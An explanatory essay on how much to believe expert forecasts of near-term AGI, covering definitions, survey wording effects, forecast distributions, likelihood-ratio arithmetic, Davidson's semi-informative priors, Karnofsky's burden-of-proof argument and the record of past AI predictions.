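# Standards of evidence for accepting expert forecasts of near-term AGI

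## What the experts forecast and what accepting a forecast means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly every cognitive task as well as capable humans. There is no agreed test for it, and experts disagree by decades about when it will arrive. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has named 2026 or 2027. AI researchers answering the latest large survey gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, or by 2098 when the surveyors worded the question differently. A minister or a student choosing a degree has to decide how far to believe these dates. This is hard because forecasts that sound alike often concern different events, and because people use "accept" to mean several different commitments.

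### What counts as AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey of the institute's standing panel of AI specialists, conducted in April and May 2026. The survey uses one of the most demanding current definitions of AGI. A system qualifies only if it is commercially available, costs no more than five times the equivalent human labour, and outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of that job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The comparison is with professionals in 2025, so the bar does not rise if people get better at their jobs with AI's help.

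AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, instead asks about "high-level machine intelligence", which its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as unaided machines being able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Taken literally, "every task" includes plumbing and surgery, which the institute's definition leaves out. However, AI Impacts' definition doesn't require anyone to be selling the system. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander requires less than either definition, only that AI be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

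The philosopher Toby Ord prefers to define the threshold by its effects. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* he forecasts "transformative AI", by which he loosely means AI that could take over the world if its goals were at odds with ours and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which climbers enter at no exact step, though at some point they are clearly inside it and later clearly above it. This vagueness does little harm when AGI is far off but much more when it is close, which is roughly where Ord thinks we are. He cites a February 2026 piece in *Nature* arguing that current systems already qualify as AGI. He would set the bar higher but calls the matter debatable.

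Some researchers agree with the *Nature* piece. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, and 22.3% said that AGI exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll used a looser definition of AGI, a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. A small online poll is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, but it is decent evidence that people learn very little from a forecast that doesn't define AGI, since about a fifth of these respondents think AGI already exists.

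### A date is one point on a curve

"AGI by 2030" can mean that 2030 is the most likely year of arrival, that AGI is as likely as not to arrive by 2030, or only that it might arrive that soon. A careful forecaster has a forecast distribution, which gives a probability for each possible arrival date, and any year quoted from it is a partial summary.

Ord uses the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Kokotajlo has published a probability distribution for when AI will be "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". The distribution peaks in 2028 (the mode), but he gives only a 27% chance that such AI will arrive by then. His median, the date by which arrival is 50% likely, is 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from 2027 to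 some point after 2050.

The peak comes before the median because AGI cannot arrive earlier than today but could arrive very late, so the probability is concentrated in the next few years and then trails off over decades. Ord also divides the forecast by American presidential term, assigning 28% to the current one, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to later years. A journalist could honestly draw the headlines "AGI possible in 2027", "AGI most likely in 2028" or "AGI by 2030" from this curve, and a reader who saw the three separately would assume they came from different forecasters.

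Kokotajlo wrote the scenario *AI 2027* with several colleagues. During the project, his median forecast for the "intelligence explosion", the point where AI rapidly speeds up its own development, moved from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The team kept 2027 in the story because it was still his most likely year and changing it would have been inconvenient. Many readers took the title as a prediction. Ord objects to giving single years because most people hear them as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

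Forecasts are also easy to confuse because they concern different milestones. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, put Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" at mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AGI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, which is much narrower than AI matching experts at everything. The group's newest forecast concerns another milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", reached when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of them, including Kokotajlo, now think it will likely happen in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately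 slows development down by much. Kokotajlo's date for AI that matches experts at everything has presumably moved earlier too, though Ord describes the 2030 median.

Others who follow the same evidence are less sure. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam rejects the trend lines behind such forecasts, arguing that AI does far worse on real work inside OpenAI and Google than on the benchmarks.

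### Current forecasts side by side

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave the range in the table to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, but declined to say how such a system would be built. The table's figures for the latest AI Impacts survey come from the Hungarian business press, in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so they were more than 18 months old when published.

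| Forecaster | When | What has to arrive | Date and probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | January and February 2025 | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | "Most likely" 2026–2027, "almost certainly" by 2030; no number | Forethought |
| Ilya Sutskever | November 2025 | AI that learns as well as a human and then becomes superhuman | "Five to twenty" years; no probability | Interview with Dwarkesh Patel |
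| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 27% by 2028, 50% by 2030, 90% only after 2050 | Forethought |
| Kokotajlo and his group | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | "Likely" in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown | Lifland and colleagues |
| Toby Ord | 2026 | Transformative AI | 50% by 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years ahead | Forethought |
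| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 80% before 2100; if it comes, 50% by 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2042 | Portfolio |
| Ege Erdil, a sceptic of short timelines | Quoted in 2026 | Full automation of remote work | 50% by 2045 | Forethought |

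Amodei's wording shifted within weeks. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes him saying at Davos in January 2025 that "we will have" such systems by 2026 or 2027. In writing that same month, he called those dates "most likely", and in a February statement he said only "possibly". The February statement also contains his boldest claim, that such systems will arrive "almost certainly no later than 2030". If that means even 90%, Amodei is far more confident about 2030 than Kokotajlo, who gives about a 50% chance by that date.

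The panel's 2050 is easy to misread in the other direction. It is a conditional median: the experts first gave 80% to AGI arriving before 2100 at all, and then dated it on the assumption that it does. To get a plain probability one multiplies. An 80% chance that it comes, times a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes, makes about 40% by 2050. The panel's 25% by 2039 becomes about 20%, and its 75% by 2065 about 60%. The date at which the panel as a whole would give even odds therefore lies somewhere in the later 2050s. (This is rough, since medians taken from different questions do not multiply exactly.)

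The table includes Erdil because Ord gives him as the example of long timelines. His forecast of 2045 is earlier than the panel's 2050, but his target is easier because remote work leaves out much of what people do. Even so, sceptics' timelines have shortened. Ord cites Helen Toner, a writer on AI policy, who observed that before ChatGPT people with "long" timelines saw no sign of AGI within thirty years, whereas many of them now expect human-level AI in ten or twenty. Outright denial has become rare, at least among the researchers Cybernews polled, of whom 3.9% said that nobody could ever build AGI.

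### How the wording moves the answer

In the first AI Impacts survey, which Katja Grace and her colleagues ran in 2016 and published in 2017, some researchers estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their median answer was 45 years. Other researchers from the same pool estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable, and their median answer was 122 years.

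An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they can do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 77 years later. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so none of them had to notice the inconsistency.

The two groups may have been answering different questions, in which case both answers could be sensible. People who hear "occupation" think of employers, regulators and customers, and of how long an economy takes to hand work over. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Scott Alexander separately estimates what he calls the diffusion gap, the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He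 gives even odds that it lasts less than ten years.

The other reading is that few respondents hold a worked-out forecast, so they make one up when asked, based on the first example that comes to mind. "Task" makes them think of a benchmark that AI recently passed, and "occupation" makes them think of a nurse on a ward. If so, neither date is a settled belief, and another wording would produce a different date.

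AI Impacts' definitions are some evidence against the deployment reading. The group told respondents answering the task question to "think feasibility, not adoption", and its wiki defines full automation of labour in terms of machines that "could be built", whether or not anyone uses them. Respondents may have skimmed this wording, but even if they read adoption into the question, about ten years of diffusion would not explain a gap this large.

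The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations has narrowed but is still more than half a century. In 2022 the forecast dates were 2059 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, a gap of 105 years. The next year, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and the dates moved up to 2047 and 2116, 69 years apart. In the latest round they are 2042 and 2098, 56 years apart. Portfolio reports that the surveyors remain unsure what causes the gap but think differences in definition and phrasing may explain part of it.

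AI Impacts also asks some respondents for the year in which a given probability is reached and others for the probability by a given year, because the same person's answers to the two may not match. Saying that "researchers expect AGI in 2042" therefore overstates the findings, since 2042 is the median answer to one particular wording. A forecast about expert-level cognitive work matches neither the task question nor the occupation question, though it is closer to the task question.

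### A forecast that somebody can check

Suppose a forecaster gives even odds that, by the end of 2031, AI will match top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The forecaster and the details that follow are invented, but the claim is close to Kokotajlo's and vague in the same places. Before people argue about the evidence for it, they need to agree on what would make it true.

The deadline for the forecast is 31 December 2031. An AI company may run a system internally for months before outsiders can try it, so the forecaster and the doubter agree that a system counts only if independent testers have had access to it by that date. This rule gives the forecaster slightly less time, which is a reason to agree on it now.

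The test uses 200 non-manual tasks from across the professions, ranging in length from an hour to several weeks. Nobody outside the testing group sees the tasks in advance. Specialists compare the AI's work with that of leading practitioners without knowing which is which, and the claim holds if the AI does at least as well on 190 of the tasks. That is one way to interpret "virtually every"; a stricter doubter might require 198. The human standard stays at today's level, an idea borrowed from the Forecasting Research Institute. The test has no cost limit because the forecaster said nothing about price, which makes the claim easier to meet than the institute's. It is also harder in one respect, because the AI must match top experts, while the institute sets the bar at the 90th percentile.

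The judge is a panel of specialists whom both sides name now and who decide by majority vote early in 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute does much the same, asking its experts for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The drawback is that the forecast becomes partly a forecast of what the panel will say. This matters a great deal when the definition of AGI is vague, but 200 scored tasks leave the panel less room to interpret the definition for itself.

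The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. The invented forecaster made no such exception, so that forecaster's claim is false if governments halt development in 2029 and the tests fail in 2031.

Stated this way, the claim can be compared with real forecasts. Kokotajlo's curve gives between a 50% and 63% chance of arrival by the end of 2031, so he is slightly bolder than the invented forecaster. Ord gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. The institute's panel does not reach 20% until 2039.

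### Three things that "accepting" can mean

This forecast gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2031. Somebody who accepts it may believe that AGI is more likely than not to arrive by then, but that requires a probability above 50%, which is higher than the forecaster's. A critic who demands proof that AGI will arrive by 2031 is asking the forecaster to defend a belief that the forecaster does not hold.

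Acceptance can also mean giving the claim a probability too high to ignore in planning. There is no official threshold, but 10% would be high enough for most purposes and 0.1% for few. People whose median forecasts are late often accept early dates in this sense. For example, the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, and a 10% chance that they would by 2027.

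Accepting a forecast can also mean acting on it, for instance by paying for a precaution. Whether a precaution is worth taking depends on the probability, what the precaution costs and what it would prevent, so a cheap one can be worth taking at a probability of 5% while a ruinously expensive one may not be at 60%.

Much of the public disagreement over timelines comes from confusing these kinds of acceptance. Ord points out that people who talk about AGI in a few years often do not expect it that soon, but think it has a decent chance and would matter enormously. More conservative people reply that ten or twenty years is more likely. Both statements are true on Ord's own curve, where the two camps differ only in emphasis. The kinds of acceptance also require different amounts of evidence, since moving a doubter from 1% to 15% takes much less than moving them past 50%.

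### Odds and the likelihood ratio

How much less is a matter of arithmetic, and it is easier in odds than in percentages. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Evidence then acts by multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

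Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance of AGI by 2031, and then a well-informed forecaster puts the chance at 50%. The reader guesses that such a forecaster would say this 60% of the time if AGI is coming by 2031, and 20% of the time if it is not, since well-informed people are sometimes overconfident. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 20, or 3. This raises the reader's odds from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 25%.

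The reader therefore moves from 10% to 25%, still well short of the forecaster's 50%. At 25% the reader still thinks the claim is probably false, but can no longer leave it out of a plan. If the forecaster would have announced even odds whatever the state of the technology, the ratio would have been 1 and the announcement, however sincere, would have left the reader at 10%. The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate. A reader who started at 1% would have ended at about 3%.

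## Setting a starting probability and a burden of proof

People who find AGI by 2031 far-fetched often say that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, a slogan Carl Sagan made famous. The less probable a claim is at the start, the stronger the evidence it needs. The burden of proof is the likelihood ratio needed to raise a claim from its starting probability to whatever level counts as acceptance. If that level is 50%, a claim that starts at 5% (odds of 1 to 19) needs evidence with a ratio of 19, and a claim that starts at 0.1% (odds of 1 to 999) needs a ratio of 999.

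Evidence that would turn up 95% of the time if AGI were coming by 2031, and 5% of the time if it were not, has a ratio of 19. Several weaker pieces can be as strong together, because the ratios of independent pieces multiply. Three pieces with a ratio of 3 each have a combined ratio of 27, which is enough for someone who started at 5%. Someone who started at 0.1% would need seven of them, and seven independent pieces of evidence about AI are hard to find.

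Ordinary-looking evidence can be enough to support an improbable claim. The chance that six particular numbers will win a lottery is one in millions, yet people believe the newspaper that prints them, because it would be very unlikely to print those six if others had been drawn.

Two people can agree about every chart and benchmark and still differ fifty-fold in how much evidence they require. They mostly disagree about the starting probability, which needs its own justification. The starting probability also has to leave out anything that will later count as evidence. Someone who starts at 10% because chatbots are impressive would be counting the same evidence twice if they then raised that figure for the same reason.

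### Counting only the years of trying

Tom Davidson estimated a starting probability of this kind for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines someone isolated since 1956, when the field of AI began with a meeting at Dartmouth. Once a year this person hears how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. The invented forecast for 2031 is similar but has no condition on price.

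In the simplest version, the person counts only years. Let f be the chance of success they would have given the first year of research. Each year of failure lowers the estimate a little, and after n such years the chance for the next year is 1 / (1/f + n). If f is 1/300, the 70 years from 1956 to 2026 lower the chance for the next year to 1/370.

To get the chance for the five years to the end of 2031, one works out the chance of failing in all of them:

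369/370 × 370/371 × 371/372 × 372/373 × 373/374 = 369/374

Each top number cancels the bottom number before it or after it, so only the first top and the last bottom survive. That leaves 5/374, or 1.3%, for success. In general:

chance of success in the next m years = m / (1/f − 1 + n + m)

The formula reproduces Davidson's published figures. He had 64 years of failure behind him in 2020 and wanted the chance of success by 2036, which is 16/379, or 4.2%, when f is 1/300, and about 20% when f is 1/2. (It uses one particular setting for how fast failure wears the estimate down. Davidson also considers a setting twice as fast, which turns the 4.2% into 3.6%.)

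Applied to the end of 2031, different values of f give these starting points and burdens:

| Chance assumed for the first year (f) | Wait that gives an even chance, judged from 1956 | Chance of AGI by the end of 2031 | Ratio needed to reach 10% | Ratio needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 year | 6.6% | 1.6 | 14 |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 2.9% | 3.8 | 34 |
| 1/300 | 299 years | 1.3% | 8.2 | 74 |
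| 1/1000 | 999 years | 0.5% | 24 | 214 |
| 1/3000 | 2,999 years | 0.2% | 68 | 614 |

The 1/2 comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who used it for events about which nothing is known. Davidson thinks it is much too high for AGI. It implies that someone in 1956 should have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year and 91% within ten years, but ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast. The answer also depends on how long each attempt is assumed to last. The ten-year figure is 83% if each attempt lasts two years instead of one, and 99% if each lasts a month.

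Such early optimism can lower later forecasts. Davidson, replying to comments on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, describes a person who in 1956 gave a 20% chance to AGI being impossible and the other 80% to Laplace's rule. By 2020, after decades of failed attempts at AGI, this person would have been more than 90% sure that it is impossible and would have given it less than a 2% chance of arriving by 2036. Somebody who had started with a probability of 1/100 instead of Laplace's 1/2 would have been less surprised by the failures and would still give AGI a 6.3% chance by 2036.

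To choose f, Davidson looks at past cases that resemble AGI in some respect. He thinks the closest are ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. He lists 11 that succeeded, with a median time to completion of 75 years, and then adjusts for the failures that the list omits. His cautious estimate is 1/300 and his optimistic one is 1/50. The data on famous mathematical conjectures are better and suggest about a 1/170 chance that somebody will solve a given open conjecture in the next year, but proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. He admits that all these arguments are fairly weak, and that he may have chosen a low range because he already knew that AGI had not arrived by 2020, which would make it too cautious.

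The date at which one starts counting matters much less. Starting in 2000, around when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, raises the 1.3% for 2031 only to 1.5%. At f = 1/300, the person in isolation already expected a wait of centuries, so a few decades of failure lower their estimate only slightly.

This weakens a common sceptical argument, that people have been trying for seventy years and have failed. A starting probability as low as 0.1% requires an f of about 1/4900. Someone who starts there must already have believed in 1956 that AGI would probably take nearly 5,000 years, and the seventy years of failure since then have barely changed their estimate. Davidson finds values of f below 1/3000 or above 1/50 hard to justify. A starting probability of 5% requires an f of 1/26, which is above that range, so it is too high based on the count of years alone.

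### Counting researchers and computing power

Far more people work on AI in 2026 than in 1960, so Davidson treats each 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI, rather than each year, as one more attempt at developing AGI.

Davidson estimates that AI research has grown 11% a year, based on the number of published papers. He sets the chance per attempt so that counting research would give the same result as counting years if AI research grew as fast as American research in general, about 4.3% a year. At 11%, each year of AI research counts as about two and a half ordinary years, so the 16 years to 2036 count as about 40, and the 80 years from 1956 to 2036 as about 198. With f at 1/300, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 40 / (299 + 198), or 8%, nearly double the 4.2% from counting years.

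The faster count raises the result, even though it adds past failures as well as future attempts, because the 299 stays the same while the attempts multiply. The 299 represents the original expectation of a long wait. With Laplace's 1/2 in place of 1/300, it shrinks to 1, and counting researchers makes almost no difference. With 1/300, counting researchers raises the 1.3% for the end of 2031 to about 2.6%, assuming that the field keeps growing at 11%.

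The estimate rises further, to 15% by 2036, if an attempt is defined as a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop a single AI system. Davidson expected a great many such increases before 2036 because chips were getting cheaper and budgets were growing fast. The estimate also rises because he gives half the weight to versions that start counting only when developers could first afford enough computing power to rival a brain, which leaves out the failures of earlier decades.

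Davidson's overall central estimate is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, within a range from 1% to 18%. It gives 30% of the weight to each of the three counts and 10% to AGI being impossible. The estimate is now several years old, and it shrinks with each year that AGI doesn't arrive. Davidson told a commenter that it would fall to about 4% if there were still no AGI at the end of 2028.

A reader commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which explains the method, called the approach "useless" because there was no clear first attempt to which anyone could sensibly assign a chance of success. The complaint has some force, since nobody can observe f and the forecast depends mostly on it. However, Davidson does not claim that research is a series of separate attempts. He also modeled AGI development as a sequence of steps that researchers must complete in order, without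 assuming how many were already done. After about fifty years of effort, the two models' yearly chances of AGI agreed to within a factor of about two.

A bigger limitation is that the method deliberately ignores how good AI already is. Davidson thought in 2021 that this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Evidence about whether that is still true in 2026 is considered after the starting probability is set.

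### The case for a moderate burden

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, asked how heavy the burden of proof on forecasts of near-term AGI should be. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he defends probabilities of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100 for AI that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

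Karnofsky's first reaction to such claims was that they were too wild, and he tries to work out why. He thinks people who react this way usually have in mind a simple way of looking at the claim that makes it very unlikely. If a founder says her startup will be the next Google, for example, people think of how few of the many startups have become anything like Google. This gives them a starting probability, and the founder then has to explain what sets her company apart. Karnofsky goes through several such ways of looking at AI and asks how low a starting probability each one supports.

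The argument that had troubled him most concerns a much larger claim than AGI. He gives a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century in history, meaning that it settles what becomes of humanity for billions of years. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, any given century has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important.

Karnofsky replies that for most of that past there were few people and hardly any technological progress, so the centuries are not alike. If there is a 10% chance that humanity will found a lasting, galaxy-wide civilisation in the next 100 centuries, the chance of it happening in any given one of them is about 1 in 1,000. He admits that this is still about a hundred times too low for his claim. To narrow the gap, he notes that the world economy grew more in the last two centuries than in all earlier centuries combined,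 and that serious work on AI is less than a century old. Readers who only want to know whether AGI will arrive by 2031 can set this argument aside, since AGI could arrive without settling the fate of the galaxy.

Davidson directly estimates the probability that AGI will arrive by a given date, giving 8% for 2036, 13% for 2060 and 20% for 2100. Karnofsky says his own figures are higher, but not by so much that the burden on further evidence is enormous. He is roughly right if the gap is measured in odds. Moving from Davidson's 13% for 2060 to Karnofsky's 50% takes a likelihood ratio of about 7, although the gap looks large in percentages. The ratio is about 8 for the 2100 figures and little more than 1 for 2036.

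But these ratios are for forecasts that look decades ahead. Reaching 50% for AGI by 2031 takes a ratio of 14 even from Laplace's generous start, and 74 from Davidson's preferred one. A 10% forecast would need ratios of only 1.6 and 8. Karnofsky's argument therefore supports calling AGI by 2031 a serious possibility much more than it supports giving it even odds.

### Why sceptics want a heavier burden

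Sceptics start lower partly because AGI would change work and society more than almost any earlier invention, and changes that large hardly ever happen. Davidson assumes that history contains two developments on that scale, allows for technology now moving faster, and concludes that f should be below 1/130. This gives a probability of at most 2.5% by the end of 2031. The objection therefore rules out a starting probability of 5% or 10%, but it gives no reason to go as low as 0.1%. It is also a rough guide, because it rests on two cases or fewer.

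Steady economic growth is also a reason to start with a lower probability of near-term AGI. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, and Karnofsky thinks the kind of AI he describes could raise this to 100% a year or more. If such a change were close, growth would probably be speeding up already, but when he wrote in 2021 it was stagnating in the richest countries. Karnofsky answers that growth has mostly accelerated over thousands of years, and that one extrapolation of this longer history shows it exploding between 2043 and 2065, though he says there are good reasons not to give that projection much weight. Another Open Philanthropy study examined whether growth could exceed 30% a year by 2100 and found both explosive growth and stagnation plausible.

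Karnofsky calls the objection reasonable and says it makes him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 and earlier, including the one for 2031. His concession counts for more because he is arguing for the lighter burden of proof.

The objection is weaker against a forecast about capability, though. The hypothetical forecaster claims only that AI will match top experts on a set of tasks by the end of 2031, and that could happen before businesses have reorganised around it and economic growth has sped up. Steady growth is mainly evidence against the view that AGI and explosive economic growth will arrive in the same few years.

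The historical record supports only part of another claim sceptics make, that AI researchers have repeatedly promised AGI and have always been wrong.

### How wrong the early predictions were

For Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) read several histories of AI and traced many well-known predictions back to their original sources. He found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that some of it was as bad as its reputation. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion in science by 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years.

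Some of the most quoted examples are less reliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky strongly denied having said it, and other researchers complained that the same article, which also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, contained invented quotations. Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep their advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. This qualifies the prediction less than Muehlhauser suggests, because Simon was explaining which jobs it would be more economical to leave to people, and his claim about what machines could do was still wrong.

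The best evidence about the field as a whole is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists. About 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. Most did not expect it soon, but well over half gave a date no later than 2022, and it had not arrived by then under any of the usual definitions.

Muehlhauser found that after about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as likely in the medium term. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about "expert systems", programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. Researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984 while warning one another against inflated expectations. The collection of predictions that Muehlhauser examined contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from between 1971 and 1992. The history therefore looks more like one period of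 serious over-optimism than seventy years of false alarms, and one such period cannot justify a very low starting probability.

A better-known study, *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, most commonly 15 to 25 years ahead. It reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failures, but the comparison with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet mistake, as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains and Armstrong and Sotala agree. According to AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, one of the groups compared was a mixture of experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who listened to experts. When AI Impacts plotted predictions by AI researchers, AGI researchers, futurists and others separately, the groups looked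 fairly different.

The comparison with past failures also needs care, because a prediction can only have failed if its date has passed. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter gaps than the rest between when they were made and the date they predicted. If their gaps are similar to the others', older predictions must have differed from newer ones, which would favor the newer ones if the older ones were bad. But AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that predictions from before and after 2000 are fairly similar when compared directly, which counts somewhat against current methods. The six predictions from before 1980 probably did give earlier dates than later ones, according to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*.

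These patterns are not very firm, because the collection is narrow. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of its individual forecasts came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Long-range forecasts in other fields do not make up for this. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for lessons in old forecasts covering ten years or more, but they were often too vague to score.

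Even if every past prediction of AGI had failed, we would learn little about when AGI will arrive. We would mainly learn that people announce AGI when it isn't coming, which lowers the likelihood ratio of an announcement rather than the starting probability. The reader in the earlier example, who moved from 10% to 25%, assumed that a well-informed forecaster would give even odds only 20% of the time when AGI was not coming. If the early history persuades that reader to raise the 20% to 40%, the ratio falls from 3 to 1.5 and the reader ends at 14%. In AI Impacts' data, people who make public predictions give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys, which is another reason for this sort of discount.

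### Whether any past cases are similar enough

All these starting probabilities rest on a reference class, a set of past cases that someone judged similar enough to AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no reference class exists for the risk that AI will wipe out humanity.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only three ways of persuading a sceptic. The forecaster can count past cases, as an insurer does with car accidents, or reason from a trusted model, as astronomers partly do when they estimate the risk from large asteroids, which no one has ever seen hit the Earth. The third way is to rely on personal judgement, which they regard as a guess expressed as a number. They say that picking a reference class always takes some intuition, so the difference between AI extinction and other events is one of degree.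 An insurer who used a different set of past accidents might get an answer 20% higher or lower, but they think human extinction caused by AI is so unlike anything that has happened that past cases cannot give odds for it.

Part of this applies to forecasts of arrival dates. Narayanan and Kapoor name the possibility of developing superintelligent AI as one of the central uncertainties, a question close to that of when AGI will arrive. They also criticise forecasters who date AGI by estimating the computing power it needs from that of the brain. Davidson's reference classes give very different answers. Values of f from 1/3000 to 1/50 give probabilities of 0.2% to 4% for AGI by the end of 2031, a spread of about 25 times, whereas the insurer's spread is about 20%.

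But if the problem is one of degree, it is less severe for forecasts of when AGI will arrive than for forecasts of human extinction. Research fields have often tried to build something difficult, and historians can say how long it took, but no technology has ever wiped out humanity. Someone forecasting AGI can also observe AI improving from year to year, and a forecast for 2031 will prove right or wrong within a few years. The objection is a good reason to distrust any single starting probability, but a much weaker reason not to set one.

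People who refuse to give a probability still have to decide what to do, and their choices can imply one. Suppose a ministry could spend £1 million now on a plan that would save it £50 million if AGI arrived by 2031. If it rejects the plan only because AGI seems too unlikely, it is treating the probability as below 2%. That figure is only an upper limit, and the refusal implies no figure if the ministry had another reason, such as an empty budget. Narayanan and Kapoor could also correctly reply that an implied number is no better founded than a stated one. They object to governments using such numbers to justify imposing burdens on the public, but they accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers.

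The ministry doesn't need a single starting probability to make its choice. Suppose it later finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20. That evidence would raise a starting probability of 0.2% to about 3.9%, and one of 4% to about 45%. These are very different beliefs about AGI, but both are above 2%, so the plan is worth paying for in either case.

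## Asking the forecaster how the system would be built

Once a reader has a starting probability, they can look for evidence that would raise or lower it, and the obvious person to ask is the forecaster. Someone who expects AGI by 2031 ought to have some idea of how people will build it. The how-to-build question is the demand that the forecaster explain this before anyone accepts the forecast. How much a missing answer should count against the forecast depends on how often people can explain an invention a few years before it exists, even though the request sounds minimal and a forecaster who can't meet it looks like a bluffer.

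### What Sutskever declined to say

Ilya Sutskever is better qualified to answer than almost anyone. He co-wrote the 2012 paper on AlexNet, an image-recognition program that helped start the current boom in AI, and he was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), Sutskever gave his range of five to twenty years and said that today's AI learns far less well than people do. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, without a teacher scoring every turn of the wheel.

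Patel asked what in machine learning could give computers this ability. Sutskever replied that the teenager has a "value function", a running sense of whether things are going well, which lets a learner correct mistakes before the task is over. A chess player who loses a piece doesn't have to finish the game to know the last few moves were bad. Patel then asked how researchers would need to change the way they train AI. Sutskever said he had a lot of opinions about this, but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely" and this was one of them.

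Oscar Davies criticised the exchange in a post whose title ends "He Has No Answer". He complains that leading figures in AI spend little time on how anyone will build AGI and a great deal on what the world will be like once it exists. He wants to hear the engineering principles, and he asks what the public is supposed to make of someone who says superintelligence is within reach but won't explain why.

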